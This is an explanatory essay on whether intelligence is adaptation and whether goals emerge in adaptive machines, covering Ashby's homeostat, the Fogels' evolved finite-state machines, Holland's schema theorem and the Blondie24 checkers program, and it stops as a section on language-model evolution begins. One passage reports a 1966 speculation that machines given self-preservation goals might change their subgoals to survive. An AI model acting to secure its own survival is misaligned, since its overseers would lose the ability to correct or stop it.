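# Is intelligence the capacity to adapt, and would AI agency then emerge on its own?

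## What it means to call intelligence an adaptive system

Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have each defended the view that intelligence is the capacity to adapt. Adaptation here means a change in a system that makes it do better in its surroundings. A kitten that has burned its paw learns to sit at a comfortable distance from the fire. A population of bacteria consists mostly of resistant strains after weeks of antibiotic. A draughts program loses less often after a thousand games. On this view, these are all the same phenomenon in different degrees, and human intelligence is a very strong case of it.

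The view matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because machines can also adapt, and because evolution, without a designer, produced animals that want things and act to get them. Some researchers infer that machines that adapt well enough will become agents without anyone designing them to. Others argue that general intelligence needs particular built-in structure, a body, or the self-maintaining organisation of living things.

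### Two separate claims

The identity claim is that intelligence and the capacity to adapt are the same thing. The engineer David Fogel, for instance, defined intelligence as a system's capability to adapt its behaviour to meet its goals in a range of environments, and the computer scientist Pei Wang defines it as adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources. The emergence claim is that strong enough adaptation produces agency without a designer specifying it. Agency here roughly means action in pursuit of goals.

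Even if intelligence is adaptation, and adaptation made us agents, it does not follow that intelligent machines will be agents. In Fogel's wording, a system adapts "to meet its goals", so it already has goals, and it could keep getting better at meeting a goal that somebody else fixed. The claim that agency will emerge requires a further premise, perhaps that adaptation will change the goals as well as the means, or that a system good enough at pursuing one goal will pick up others. Either may be true, but both are claims about how particular systems change, which no definition can establish. Someone could also hold that intelligence is reasoning, not adaptation, and still expect adaptation to produce agents, since natural selection presumably made agents long before it made reasoners.

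A person who links intelligence to adaptation may also mean something weaker than that they are identical. They may mean that adaptation is necessary for intelligence, which awkwardly implies that a chess program whose code never changes is not intelligent even if it beats every human player. Or they may mean that adaptation is sufficient, which makes a thermostat intelligent. Identity requires more than both together, because two properties can always occur together and still be different. Even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys, having a heart would not be the same property as having kidneys. If intelligence and adaptive capability are the same thing, any gain in one is a gain in the other, and a full account of adaptation fully explains intelligence. Much of the evidence that people offer for identity, such as the fact that clever animals are good learners, supports only the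 claim that adaptation is necessary.

### Three timescales

Adaptation happens at three speeds. The fastest is adjustment within a fixed repertoire, such as the pupil narrowing in the same way whenever light is bright. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby put coughing in this class, as an inborn response that individual experience hardly changes. Ashby was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines.

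Learning within a lifetime is slower and changes the repertoire itself. In one of Ashby's examples, a student using a compound microscope sees an object too far to the right and has to push the slide further right to centre it, because the microscope reverses the usual relation between hand and eye. No inborn mechanism could have prepared the student for this reversal. The student is clumsy at first but makes the correct movements after a few days.

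Evolution, the slowest of the three, changes a population over generations. The cough fits its purpose because animals less able to clear their windpipes were less likely to survive. Each slower process shapes the faster ones. Evolution supplied both the reflexes and the ability to learn, and learning determines which quick adjustments an individual can make.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby wanted to know how a purely mechanical system could change its behaviour for the better. In 1948, at Barnwood House, a mental hospital near Gloucester, he had a machine to demonstrate his answer, the homeostat. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared its appearance to four storage batteries set in a square, and reported that Ashby thought it the closest thing yet to a synthetic human brain. That was a strong claim for a simple device with four magnets and some switches, but its simplicity lets us see everything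 that happens in it, which is rare among systems that people call adaptive.

The homeostat is based on the idea that a living thing has to keep certain quantities, such as body temperature and blood acidity, within limits. Ashby called these quantities essential variables. In the homeostat, the positions of four magnets represent them, and "within limits" means not too far from the centre.

Each of the four units has a magnet on a pivot. The further the magnet swings from its center, the larger the current the unit sends to the other three. The three currents each unit receives run through coils that push its magnet one way or the other, and another coil can feed the unit's own output back into it. A commutator sets the direction of each incoming current, and a potentiometer sets what fraction of it reaches the coil. If someone pushes one magnet, all four move, and their movements change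 the currents, which change the movements again.

Depending on the settings, the currents either oppose the disturbance and return the magnets to the centre, or amplify it and drive them away at increasing speed. So far the homeostat is an elaborate thermostat, and whoever set the dials has determined whether it works.

Ashby then replaced the operator's manual settings with an automatic stepping switch in each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, which put different values into the circuit, and Ashby took those values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet returns. The machine does not calculate which position would be better. The stepping stops only when a combination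 keeps all the magnets within their limits. Ashby called this property ultrastability.

Ashby first tested it on a single unit that fed back into itself. He reversed the connection by hand, so that the current which had corrected the magnet now drove it outwards. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and this time three positions failed before the fourth worked. Ashby compared the result with an autopilot. If a mechanic connects a plane's ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary autopilot will keep increasing the plane's roll. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll, but only until it was large enough to trip the homeostat's switches.

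A later test is more interesting for the emergence claim. According to Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, which retells the book's chapter on the machine, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of while designing the machine. The magnets became unstable, the switches stepped, and the machine settled on a wiring that was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable again.

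So nobody designed the solution, but Ashby did set the goal, which consisted only of his decision that the relay would close at 45 degrees. He wrote that the system may seek an inappropriate goal if the limits that trigger its switches do not match the quantities that need protecting. As a human parallel, he described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain but was otherwise healthy. Her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Whatever her ability to learn, she lacked the pain signal that should have triggered it.

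Ashby also argued that a change can seem spontaneous because the observer can't see its cause. Someone who sees only the homeostat's magnets will see their behaviour change abruptly for no visible reason, but the change is predictable to anyone who can also see the switches. Ashby (1947) had already argued mathematically that if one variable in a system jumps between two values, the rest of the system will appear to reorganise itself spontaneously. According to an introduction to one of his later papers, in Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), he attributed the homeostat's novelty purely to its built-in randomisation, not to any innate tendency to change. Anyone who reports that a drive has emerged on its own in a machine has to rule out a hidden cause of this kind.

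The homeostat shows two of the three timescales. Its currents adjust within a fixed wiring, and its switches change the wiring, which is a crude kind of learning. In a lecture on ultrastability, Di Paolo (2006) matched these to two sorts of disturbance that Ashby thought organisms meet, namely frequent small knocks and occasional lasting changes in their conditions. The homeostat does not evolve, because it makes no copies of itself. It also learns poorly. It has no partial success and simply fails until it succeeds completely. If it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has to start again from nothing. Its method also fails against a danger that strikes without warning, because the magnets have to drift outwards before any switch moves.

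### A thousand adjustments

Ashby thought the homeostat's most serious defect was its slowness. He asked what would happen if it had to stabilize a thousand variables instead of four. If each of the N variables independently has a chance p = 1/2 of stabilizing in any given second, the average time for the whole system to stabilize depends on how its parts are connected.

| Arrangement | Average wait | With N = 1,000 and p = ½ |
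|---|---|---|
| All must succeed in the same second | 1/pᴺ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds |
| One after another, each success kept | N/p | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes |
| All at once, each success kept | the longest of N separate waits | about 11 seconds |

When everything has to come right together, the wait is about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries, a number that Ashby calls outside even astronomical duration. When the variables settle in turn, each takes two seconds on average and the thousand take 2,000. When they all work at the same time and each stays put once it has succeeded, roughly half of those remaining settle in every second: 500 are left after one second, 250 after two, and about one after ten. The last straggler finishes, on average, after some 11 seconds. (Ashby prints about eight minutes and about half a second for the two faster arrangements. He seems to have multiplied by p where his own formulas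 divide by it, and his estimate for the parallel case leaves out the wait for the slowest variable. The argument survives the slip easily.)

All three rows have the same components and the same chance of success. They differ in whether one part can settle independently of the rest, and whether it then stays settled. Ashby gives the example of a crystal, which grows in minutes for the same reason. Billions of molecules would never fall into place together by chance, but a single molecule can join a crystal that has already begun to form, whatever the others are doing.

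Later work supports this. Battle, in *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, put a simulated homeostat into a simulated robot and found that adding units lengthened the time it took. In *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1956), Ashby recorded what he considered a better proof that learning parts must be separated.

Completely separating the parts of an adaptive system does not work either. A learner driver who tries to change gear may also steer the car toward the pavement, and has to learn to keep the two actions apart. But other actions have to work together, and a brain made of a thousand unconnected pieces could not coordinate them. Ashby concluded that an adaptive system needs parts that are temporarily and partially independent, and he spent the rest of the book on such systems.

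Even in the simplest machine, the power to adapt depends on how the system is divided before any adapting starts. This division is a case of built-in structure, meaning whatever a system has before it learns. A defender of the identity claim can reply that an earlier, slower round of adaptation produced the division, as evolution produced the divisions of the brain. That seems a fair reply for animals. For a machine, it leaves open whether waiting for that slower round is practical or an engineer has to put the structure in. Ashby took a position somewhere in between. He thought the details of an adaptive system could be random, but not the general type of its parts.

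### How selection and training work

The two faster arrangements succeed because they keep what works. Adding copying produces the loop behind all evolution, which consists of variation, selection and inheritance. Variation produces individuals that differ. Selection means that some of them leave more copies than others. Inheritance means that the copies resemble their originals, so the next round of variation starts from what has already worked and small improvements can add up to large ones. Natural selection is this loop running in a population without anyone choosing which variants are copied. Ashby described his own theory as, in a sense, one of the natural selection of behaviour patterns, in which stable patterns replace unstable ones. The comparison holds only in part, because the homeostat has one wiring at a time and discards it when it fails, while a population carries many variants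 at once.

Engineers use the same loop in evolutionary computation. They vary a population of candidate solutions, score each one, keep the better ones and repeat. The scoring rule, called the fitness function, states a goal, and a person usually writes it. Biologists also speak of an organism's fitness, but nobody set a standard for organisms to meet; some left more descendants than others. This difference deserves attention when people cite evolution as a precedent for what machines will do.

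Reinforcement learning works on a single learner. A program acts and receives a number called a reward, and a learning rule alters the program so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. To discover good actions, the program has to try some that it does not yet favour, so the process involves variation and selection but no copying. People usually supply the reward, either directly as a rule or indirectly by training a second program to predict human judgments. The engineering essay *Search versus design* groups methods of this kind together as search, in which people specify an objective and an optimisation process evaluates many possible artefacts and picks the one that ranks highest. It argues that the results are very unlike designed products, which people can understand by taking them apart into subsystems. The emergence claim is worth taking seriously for machines because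 an engineer who writes the objective has not written, or even seen, everything that the chosen artefact will do.

For language models, the systems behind current chatbots, training must also be distinguished from use. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, using an enormous body of writing. Developers often train the model further by reinforcement learning. In ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed. The model can still do better on a task after receiving examples or corrections in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but it loses this improvement when the material leaves the input, unless the material has been stored elsewhere. An AI agent, in the usual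 commercial sense, is a program that runs a language model in a loop and connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model's outputs can trigger actions, and the program feeds the results back to the model as new input.

Whether a language model adapts therefore depends on whether it is being trained or used. It plainly adapts during training. During use its parameters are fixed, so it looks like a system that adjusts within a repertoire, but the repertoire is very large, and in-context learning does within minutes some of what an animal does by learning. If a developer later trains on records of that use, the use becomes part of the training process.

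### Whether the definition covers too much

If adaptation is sufficient for intelligence, then thermostats, immune systems and plants are intelligent, and many people think this refutes the claim that intelligence is the capacity to adapt. The homeostat, for example, recovers from disturbances its designer never foresaw, which most machines of its day could not do, yet it has almost no memory and nothing we would call thought.

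A definition of intelligence that requires learning excludes the thermostat, which only adjusts, but includes the homeostat. The immune system is harder to exclude, and requiring learning doesn't do it. During an infection, certain white blood cells mutate the genes for their antibodies. The cells whose antibodies bind the invader best multiply most, and some of their descendants persist for years. This process combines variation, selection and inheritance within one body's lifetime, and it leaves a lasting memory.

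One reply is that intelligence comes in degrees, and we hesitate to call a thermostat intelligent because it has so little. This seems reasonable, but anyone who defends it has to say what the degrees measure. The usual answer is breadth, the range of surroundings in which a system can come to do well. A thermostat copes with one kind of change, an immune system copes with many kinds of invaders, and a person copes with problems as different as filing taxes and riding a bicycle. Ranking them by breadth puts the thermostat lowest and the person highest, an order most people would accept.

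Breadth is an imprecise measure, though. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, examines adaptation to the environment as one of six rival definitions, alongside IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward, learning efficiency and prediction, and favours prediction combined with the ability to benefit from it. He judges them by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's standards, under which a good scientific definition should stay close to the ordinary concept, be exact, help in formulating general laws, and be simple. Chen warns that a definition may be imprecise when a word such as "broad" or "complex" plays a significant role in it, because people can read the word as they like. The immune system, for example, meets a vast number of different molecules in a lifetime, which could count as one environment or as millions. Until someone specifies how to count, people can choose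 whichever count gives the ranking they already had in mind.

Other writers accept the consequence. Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, defines intelligence as "adaptively-variable behavior during the lifetime of the individual", a definition he takes from a 1974 book on animal behaviour by David Stenhouse, and applies it to plants. His evidence includes seedlings of *Polygonum cespitosum*, a weed. In dry soil, the seedlings grew a much larger root system and a much smaller shoot. In shade, they grew leaves with a far greater area, which partly made up for the poor light. Trewavas interprets this as the seedlings perceiving a shortage and responding in a way that suits it. He even says that life itself is intelligent. He answers the complaint that intelligence is what IQ tests measure by saying that these tests measure scholastic aptitude, and only in humans.

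Trewavas distinguishes an adaptive response from mere adjustment by requiring that it improve the probability of survival. This excludes the thermostat, which has no survival to improve. Read strictly, the requirement seems to exclude most software for the same reason, although Trewavas cites artificial intelligence as a case of adaptive behaviour.

Trewavas and his critics differ mainly over whether the word "intelligence" fits the growth of roots in dry soil, and observation will not settle that. By Carnap's standards, the question is whether the wide usage helps anyone find general laws. Trewavas can point out that calcium signalling carries information about the surroundings in both plant and animal cells, and that plants have several kinds of memory. A sceptic can reply that much of what the seedlings do looks like an evolved response to a trigger. That would be adjustment within a fixed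 repertoire, and any cleverness would belong to the evolutionary history of the species. The sceptic seems to have the stronger argument about the drought response, and less clearly so about memory. The objection as a whole defeats the bare claim that whatever adapts is intelligent, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. Intelligence could still be identified with the capacity to adapt if it is treated as a matter of degree and the measure is stated. Either way, the claim that agency would emerge on its own is unaffected, because calling Ashby's homeostat slightly intelligent does not give it any goal that he did not build in.

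### Two senses of agency

How to tell whether a goal has appeared in a machine depends on what it means to have a goal. There are two main accounts of this.

On the first view, goals are something an observer attributes to a system. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, took this view in a short 2016 essay. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton started from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and saw that it did not explain what a goal is or how to tell that a system has one. He borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that having a goal is a matter of the stance an observer takes towards a thing. The resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as wanting to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing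 it does better to think about its parts. For Sutton, a goal-seeking system is one that we understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

By that standard the homeostat has a goal, because a visitor who pushes a magnet can predict that it will come back, even if the visitor doesn't know which of the 390,625 wirings is in use. But few people would conclude that the machine cares where its magnets are.

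On the second account, an agent's goals must be its own. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave an influential version in a 2009 paper. They define an agent as an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings, is a source of activity in its dealings with them, and regulates those dealings by norms that come from its own conditions for continuing to exist. A bacterium qualifies because it must find food to continue existing. Ashby's homeostat doesn't qualify, because a magnet at 60 degrees does the machine no harm and counts as a failure only by a limit that Ashby set and could have changed. Trewavas's plants would probably qualify, and he does call them purposeful agents. If agency is tied to life in this way, clever behaviour alone can't make a system an agent.

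Writers on AI often use a looser vocabulary. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, Dias Ferreira (2026) points out that feedback explains how a system regulates itself towards an active target, but not how one of many possible targets becomes the active one. He observes that most present AI agents act only after a request, a schedule or some other outside event triggers them, however sophisticated their subsequent steps are. But his category of autonomous agents includes both systems that generate their own goals and systems whose goals somebody has fully transferred to them, as well as programs that learn games by playing against themselves. "Autonomous" in this sense means that no one currently holds authority over what the system may do, regardless of where its goals came from.

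The claim that agency would emerge on its own therefore has a modest reading and a strong one. The modest reading is that adaptation will produce systems whose behaviour we can best predict by attributing to them goals that nobody specified. We can settle whether this is true with enough observations of their behaviour and a good record of what the designers asked for. The strong reading adds that the goals will be the system's own. To settle that, we also need a theory of what makes a goal belong to the system that pursues it.

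For any system that adapts, we can ask what adapted, who supplied the goal, and whether any goal or drive appeared that nobody had put there. In the homeostat, the positions of four switches adapted. Ashby supplied the goal when he set the relays to close at 45 degrees. No new goal appeared, although the machine did find a wiring that he had never thought of for a glass fibre.

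## Lawrence and David Fogel's evolved programs

In the early 1960s, many researchers who wanted to build an intelligent machine studied how people solve problems and wrote the steps into a program. Lawrence Fogel, an engineer at General Dynamics in San Diego, proposed instead to imitate evolution, the process that had produced people. He called his method evolutionary programming. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel write in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines* that it began as an alternative way of generating artificial intelligence.

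Evolution is the obvious method to try for anyone who equates intelligence with adaptation, because it is the one process we know of that has turned unintelligent things into intelligent ones. It also doesn't require the engineer to have a theory of how an expert thinks. In *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, Chellapilla and Fogel argue that programs built from human expertise can mostly handle only problems that people have largely solved already, whereas evolution requires only a way to tell which of two solutions is better. The fitness function makes that comparison, and a person usually writes it.

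Lawrence Fogel argued that intelligent behaviour combines the ability to predict one's surroundings with the ability to turn each prediction into "a suitable response in light of some objective". Chen favours a similar definition, prediction plus the ability to benefit from it. Fogel's son David defined intelligence as adapting behaviour to meet goals, which keeps the objective but doesn't mention prediction. Watts, in *Intelligent Information Systems*, quotes this definition from David's book on checkers.

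### Evolving a finite-state machine

Lawrence Fogel represented the environment as a string of symbols and the predictor as a finite-state machine. The machine has a fixed number of internal conditions, called states, and its current state is its only memory. A table lists the symbol it outputs and the state it enters next for each combination of current state and input symbol.

In the version that Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, described, a random mutation of one machine produces one offspring, both run through the history so far, and the higher scorer becomes the next parent. The same three men published a book in 1966, *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*, with experiments on small populations. David Fogel (1994), in *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, sets out the general procedure:

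1. Make a population of parent machines.
2. Run each parent through the symbols observed so far. After each symbol, compare its output with the symbol that actually came next, and score it by a payoff function.
3. Copy each parent with one or more random mutations. A mutation can change an output symbol, change which state follows, add a state, delete a state, or change the starting state.
4. Score the offspring in the same way.
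5. Keep the best machines as the next parents.
6. After several rounds, let the best machine predict a symbol that nobody has observed yet. Add the true symbol to the record and return to step 2.

According to *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, a set of lecture slides on the book, the first experiments began with identical five-state machines and kept the best three from a pool of three parents and three offspring. Later runs subtracted 0.01 from a machine's score for every state it had. Without such a penalty, a machine can grow until it stores the whole record, one state per symbol, without finding any pattern.

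### One generation by hand

Suppose the record so far is 1101101. All three parents are copies of this two-state machine, which starts in state A:

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | predict 1, stay in A | predict 1, go to B |
| B | predict 0, go to A | predict 1, go to A |

The machine reads the first six symbols and predicts a successor for each. The actual successors are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Each parent now has one offspring with a single mutation.

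| Machine | Its six predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each parent | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 4 |
| Offspring 1: in B, on reading 1, predict 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 6 |
| Offspring 2: in A, on reading 1, stay in A | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 4 |
| Offspring 3: start in B | 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 3 |

Offspring 1 survives, along with two of the four machines that scored 4. Offspring 1 reads the seventh symbol, a 1, and predicts another 1, which is right if the pattern 110 continues.

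A machine with only one state could not have scored 6. It has to make the same prediction after every 1, but in this sequence a 1 is sometimes followed by a 1 and sometimes by a 0. The second state lets the machine record which of the two 1s it has just read. The mutation put this memory to use, though nobody had programmed in the fact that the pattern was three symbols long.

Offspring 2 has different wiring from its parent but makes exactly the same predictions, so the two get the same score. David Fogel stresses that selection acts only on behaviour, and that very different structures can produce the same behaviour. The programmer chooses whether to keep offspring that tie with their parents. Fogel and Fogel (1986) kept them in later experiments, described in the army report *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*. On a repeating twelve-symbol sequence, this produced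 a perfect predictor, but no sooner than before.

### What the machines learned about primes

The book's best-known experiment used the prime numbers. Each position in the sequence held a 1 if its number was prime and a 0 if it was not, so the sequence began 01101010001. Each generation had five machines, and ten rounds of mutation and selection came before each prediction.

The machines ended up predicting quite well with very few states, but this is less impressive than it sounds because primes become rarer as the numbers grow. A machine that always predicts 0 is right for 75 of the first 100 numbers and 832 of the first 1,000, and the penalty for extra states favours the simplest machine that does this.

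Fogel and his co-authors then changed the scoring. Correctly predicting a 1 now earned as many points as there were 0s before it, and correctly predicting a 0 earned as many points as there were 1s before it, which made primes much more valuable to predict. They also let the machines see more of the record. They found that the machines quickly came to treat multiples of 2 and 3 as not prime, and there was some sign of the same for multiples of 5.

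This is a real regularity that nobody had programmed in, but it is not the concept of a prime number. A machine can pick out multiples of 2 and 3 by counting positions in sixes, and six states are enough for that. No finite-state machine could predict the whole sequence. One that always predicted correctly would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, but the primes never settle into a repeating pattern.

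The experiment also shows how much the result depended on the payoff. The machines mostly learned that primes are rare under one scoring rule, and learned something about divisibility under another. Only the people who ran the experiment found divisibility more interesting.

Other sequences exposed the same weakness. Fogel and Fogel tried 101001000..., in which each string of 0s is one longer than the last. They called it an "I.Q. test" sequence, since a person can easily state the rule. In one of seven runs, the machines were clearly predicting mainly 0s after about 220 predictions, and the Fogels expected them to settle into predicting only 0s. The 1966 experiments with signals were similarly disappointing. The researchers made four groups of four signals, with similar peaks and valleys within each group, and evolved a machine on each signal. Every machine predicted its own signal very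 well, but none could sort the others into the groups a person would see.

The results with changing surroundings were better. Fogel and Fogel repeated the cycle 0132 fifteen times, then the cycle 331022 fifteen times, and then returned to the first. The machines' predictions got worse at the first change, then recovered to five correct symbols out of six. When 0132 came back, one machine could still predict it perfectly. Ashby's homeostat would have had to start over. The evolved machines probably kept their earlier success because each new generation had to score well on the whole record, including the part from before the change.

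### The charge of slow search on toy problems

Critics of the early work called it slow search on toy problems, and the Fogels' own figures partly support them. In one run on the repeating sequence 101110011101, a perfect predictor appeared at the 63rd prediction, and the program evaluated 12,603 offspring over 196 predictions. Another test used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A ten-state machine can predict these digits perfectly, but after 3,020 predictions the evolved machines had been right 42 per cent of the time, well above the 10 per cent expected from random guessing.

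The speed also depended on settings that people chose. No perfect predictor had appeared in thirty earlier runs on the twelve-symbol cycle. The Fogels then set the chance that a mutation would add a state to 30 per cent and the chance that it would delete one to 10 per cent, and five of ten runs produced perfect predictors. As with the homeostat, how well the system adapted depended on structure that existed before it began adapting.

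The Fogels replied partly by locating intelligence in the process that keeps producing suitable machines, not in any one machine. According to *Evolutionary Programming*, a second set of slides on the book, this process consistently outperformed people who had ten symbols of memory and had to predict the next. The slides answer the complaint that the machines were changing while the people were not by saying that the test was of the whole evolving system. That is consistent with the Fogels' definitions, but it doesn't make the sequences any harder to predict.

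### What Holland's schema theorem proves

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, offered a theoretical reason to think evolutionary search could be efficient. His *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) describes adaptation in general terms, whether it happens in a species, an economy or a program. Each case has structures, operators that change them, and a measure of how well each structure performs in its environment. Even this general theory assumes a measure of performance and does not explain where it comes from.

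Holland's method, the genetic algorithm, represents each candidate as a string of 0s and 1s. A string's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness. Two parent strings swap everything after a randomly chosen point, a step called crossover that Lawrence Fogel did not use with his machines. Occasionally, a mutation flips a bit.

A schema is a pattern with blanks. The schema 1####, for example, covers every five-bit string that starts with 1. Each five-bit string fits 2⁵, or 32, schemata, so scoring one string gives a little information about all of them. Holland called this implicit parallelism. It suggests that the algorithm explores many more schemata than it has strings.

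The schema theorem gives a lower limit on how many strings will fit a schema H in the next generation, on average:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) × f(H)/f̄ × (1 − p_c·d/(L−1) − o·p_m)

Here m(H, t) is the number of strings that match H now, f(H) is their average fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The bracket allows for damage from crossover, which happens with probability p_c, and from mutation, which changes each bit with probability p_m. L is the length of a string, d is the distance between the first and last fixed positions in the schema, and o is the number of fixed positions.

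David Fogel's paper gives an example population of four strings, 01101, 11000, 01000 and 10011, with fitnesses of 169, 576, 64 and 361 and an average of 292.5. Two of them start with 1 and so match the pattern 1####, and their average fitness is 468.5. Selection alone would therefore give 2 × 468.5/292.5, or about 3.2 copies of the pattern in the next generation. Crossover cannot break a pattern with only one fixed position, so with a mutation rate of 0.01 the lower bound on the expected number of copies is still about 3.17.

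The schema 1###0 does worse because any crossover point might separate its two fixed ends. The only string that fits it, 11000, is the fittest of the four, but with a crossover rate of 0.8, the guaranteed number of copies drops from 1.97 to about 0.35. Patterns that do better than average tend to spread if they are short, but long ones may not, however good they are.

The theorem proves this for one generation at a time. The averages change as the population changes, so an advantage in one generation may disappear in the next. The theorem doesn't show that good short patterns will combine into good long ones, which is a separate conjecture called the building block hypothesis. David Fogel found the evidence for it unclear. He cites experiments by Syswerda in which mixing parents bit by bit, which breaks up such blocks, generally gave better solutions with less computation than one-point crossover.

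Nor does the theorem show that the algorithm will find the best solution. Selection in proportion to fitness can lose the best string at any generation. Always keeping the best string guarantees success eventually, but not within any particular time. If the strings become too alike too soon, crossover only reproduces the parents, and further progress depends on rare mutations. So Holland gave a reason why evolutionary search can beat blind guessing, but he did not answer the complaint that it is slow. (The later no-free-lunch theorems also rule out any search method that is best on every possible problem.)

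### Blondie24

A stronger reply came from the game of checkers, also called draughts. In 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky quoted his colleague Allen Newell as doubting that a win, loss or draw at the end of a game gave a machine enough information to learn from in any practical time. Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel tested this with checkers. David Fogel's book about the project calls the resulting program Blondie24.

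They evolved neural networks that judged board positions. To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead, had the network rate the positions that could result, and picked the move with the best outcome against a strong reply. The final design took 32 numbers as input, one for each playable square. Its first layer had 91 units, one for each square section of the board from three-by-three up to the full eight-by-eight. Layers of 40 and 10 units followed, then a single output between −1 and 1. The network had 5,046 adjustable weights and biases.

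The first population was fifteen random networks. Each produced one offspring, a copy with small random changes to every weight. All thirty then played five games each as red against randomly chosen opponents from the population, scoring 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss. The opponents were scored too, so each network played an average of ten scored games per generation. The fifteen with the most points became the next parents. The networks got no feedback on which games had earned their points. Chellapilla and Fogel ran this for 840 generations, or about 126,000 games, which took six months on a desktop computer.

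They then played the best network against 165 people on a gaming website, without telling them that their opponent was a program. It won 94 games, drew 32 and lost 39. Its rating of about 2,046 put it in the expert class, which begins at 2,000, and above 99.61 per cent of the site's rated players. Chellapilla and Fogel (1999) had tested an earlier network over 100 games in *Co-evolving checkers-playing programs using only win, lose, or draw*, and it reached a rating of 1,750. The later network still lost all six of its games against players rated 2,200 or higher.

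How much of this was due to evolution depends partly on what the program was given at the start. It was given more than HPCwire (2000) suggested when it reported that the program knew only the rules and "a few basics" and had to teach itself without help from its programmers.

| People supplied | Evolution found |
|---|---|
| The rules and the list of legal moves | The 5,046 weights and biases |
| Look-ahead search, four half-moves deep in training and usually eight against people | How much a king is worth, between limits of 1 and 3 |
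| The encoding of the board, with one's own pieces positive and the opponent's negative | How large the random changes to each weight should be |
| A first layer divided into sections of the board | |
| The difference in piece counts, fed directly to the output | |
| The values of winning and losing, in the search and in the scoring | |

A program that looks ahead and simply counts pieces already plays decent checkers, so Chellapilla and Fogel matched the network against one that did only that. In fourteen games with both sides searching to the same depth, the network won ten, lost one and drew three. These totals include unfinished games that another checkers program played to the end. They estimated the difference at about 400 rating points. This is good evidence that evolution had found something about position that nobody had put in, although they could not identify what it was.

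In a second match, both programs had two minutes of computing time instead, which let the simpler one look further ahead. The network won eight games, lost two and drew four. Chellapilla and Fogel call this decisive, but by their own test, equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided about 11 per cent of the time.

The aim of winning was built into their program, so they go too far when they also ask us to imagine learning the game as the networks did, without being told its object. The program gave any position that was already won a value of exactly 1 and any lost position −1, so the search favored wins whenever it reached the end of a game. The networks had to learn only which unfinished positions lead to a win.

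Still, the experiment largely answers Newell's objection, because a few points spread over several games, together with the help in the table, were enough to evolve an expert player on ordinary hardware. It is weaker evidence against the charge about toy problems, since checkers has fixed rules and a clear winner. Human knowledge also produced a much stronger player. Chinook, a checkers program with hand-chosen features and a complete table of endgames with up to eight pieces, had a rating of 2,814.

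### Whether the programs acquired goals

In the prediction experiments and in Blondie24, the population adapted but the individual programs did not. The network that played 165 people did not learn from those games. On David Fogel's definition, the intelligent system is presumably the six-month process that produced the network, rather than the network itself. In both cases people set the goal, by rewarding correctly predicted symbols or by awarding points for wins.

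Behaviour that nobody specified did appear, most suggestively in David Fogel's work on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. He let finite-state machines play each other repeatedly and kept the high scorers. The population started out random and quickly came to cooperate. A typical evolved machine kept cooperating after both players cooperated and kept defecting after both defected, so a purely selfish opponent could not exploit it for long.

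The payoffs explain why these machines cooperate without any new goal, though an observer might reasonably say that the machines want to cooperate. Over many rounds, two cooperators earn more points than two defectors, and Fogel had decided what earned points.

According to the slides, the 1966 book closes by speculating that if people gave such machines the goal of self-preservation, the machines might begin to show self-awareness, in the limited sense of being able to describe what their survival depends on. A machine that could model itself accurately could also change its subgoals to help itself survive. This is an early version of the idea that adaptation could produce agency, but people would still supply the main goal, and the machine would set only its subgoals. The prediction experiments could not have tested this idea because, although the machines' survival depended on their scores,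 they received no information about survival and could do nothing except predict the next symbol.

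## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: evolution with language models

A random mutation to one of the Fogels' finite-state machines always produces another machine that runs, though usually a worse one, whereas a random change to ordinary computer code nearly always breaks it. People who wanted to evolve longer programs therefore had to write mutation rules by hand, and good rules were hard to design. A language model trained on code removes much of this difficulty because it can take a whole program as input and propose a sensible change that leaves the program able to run.

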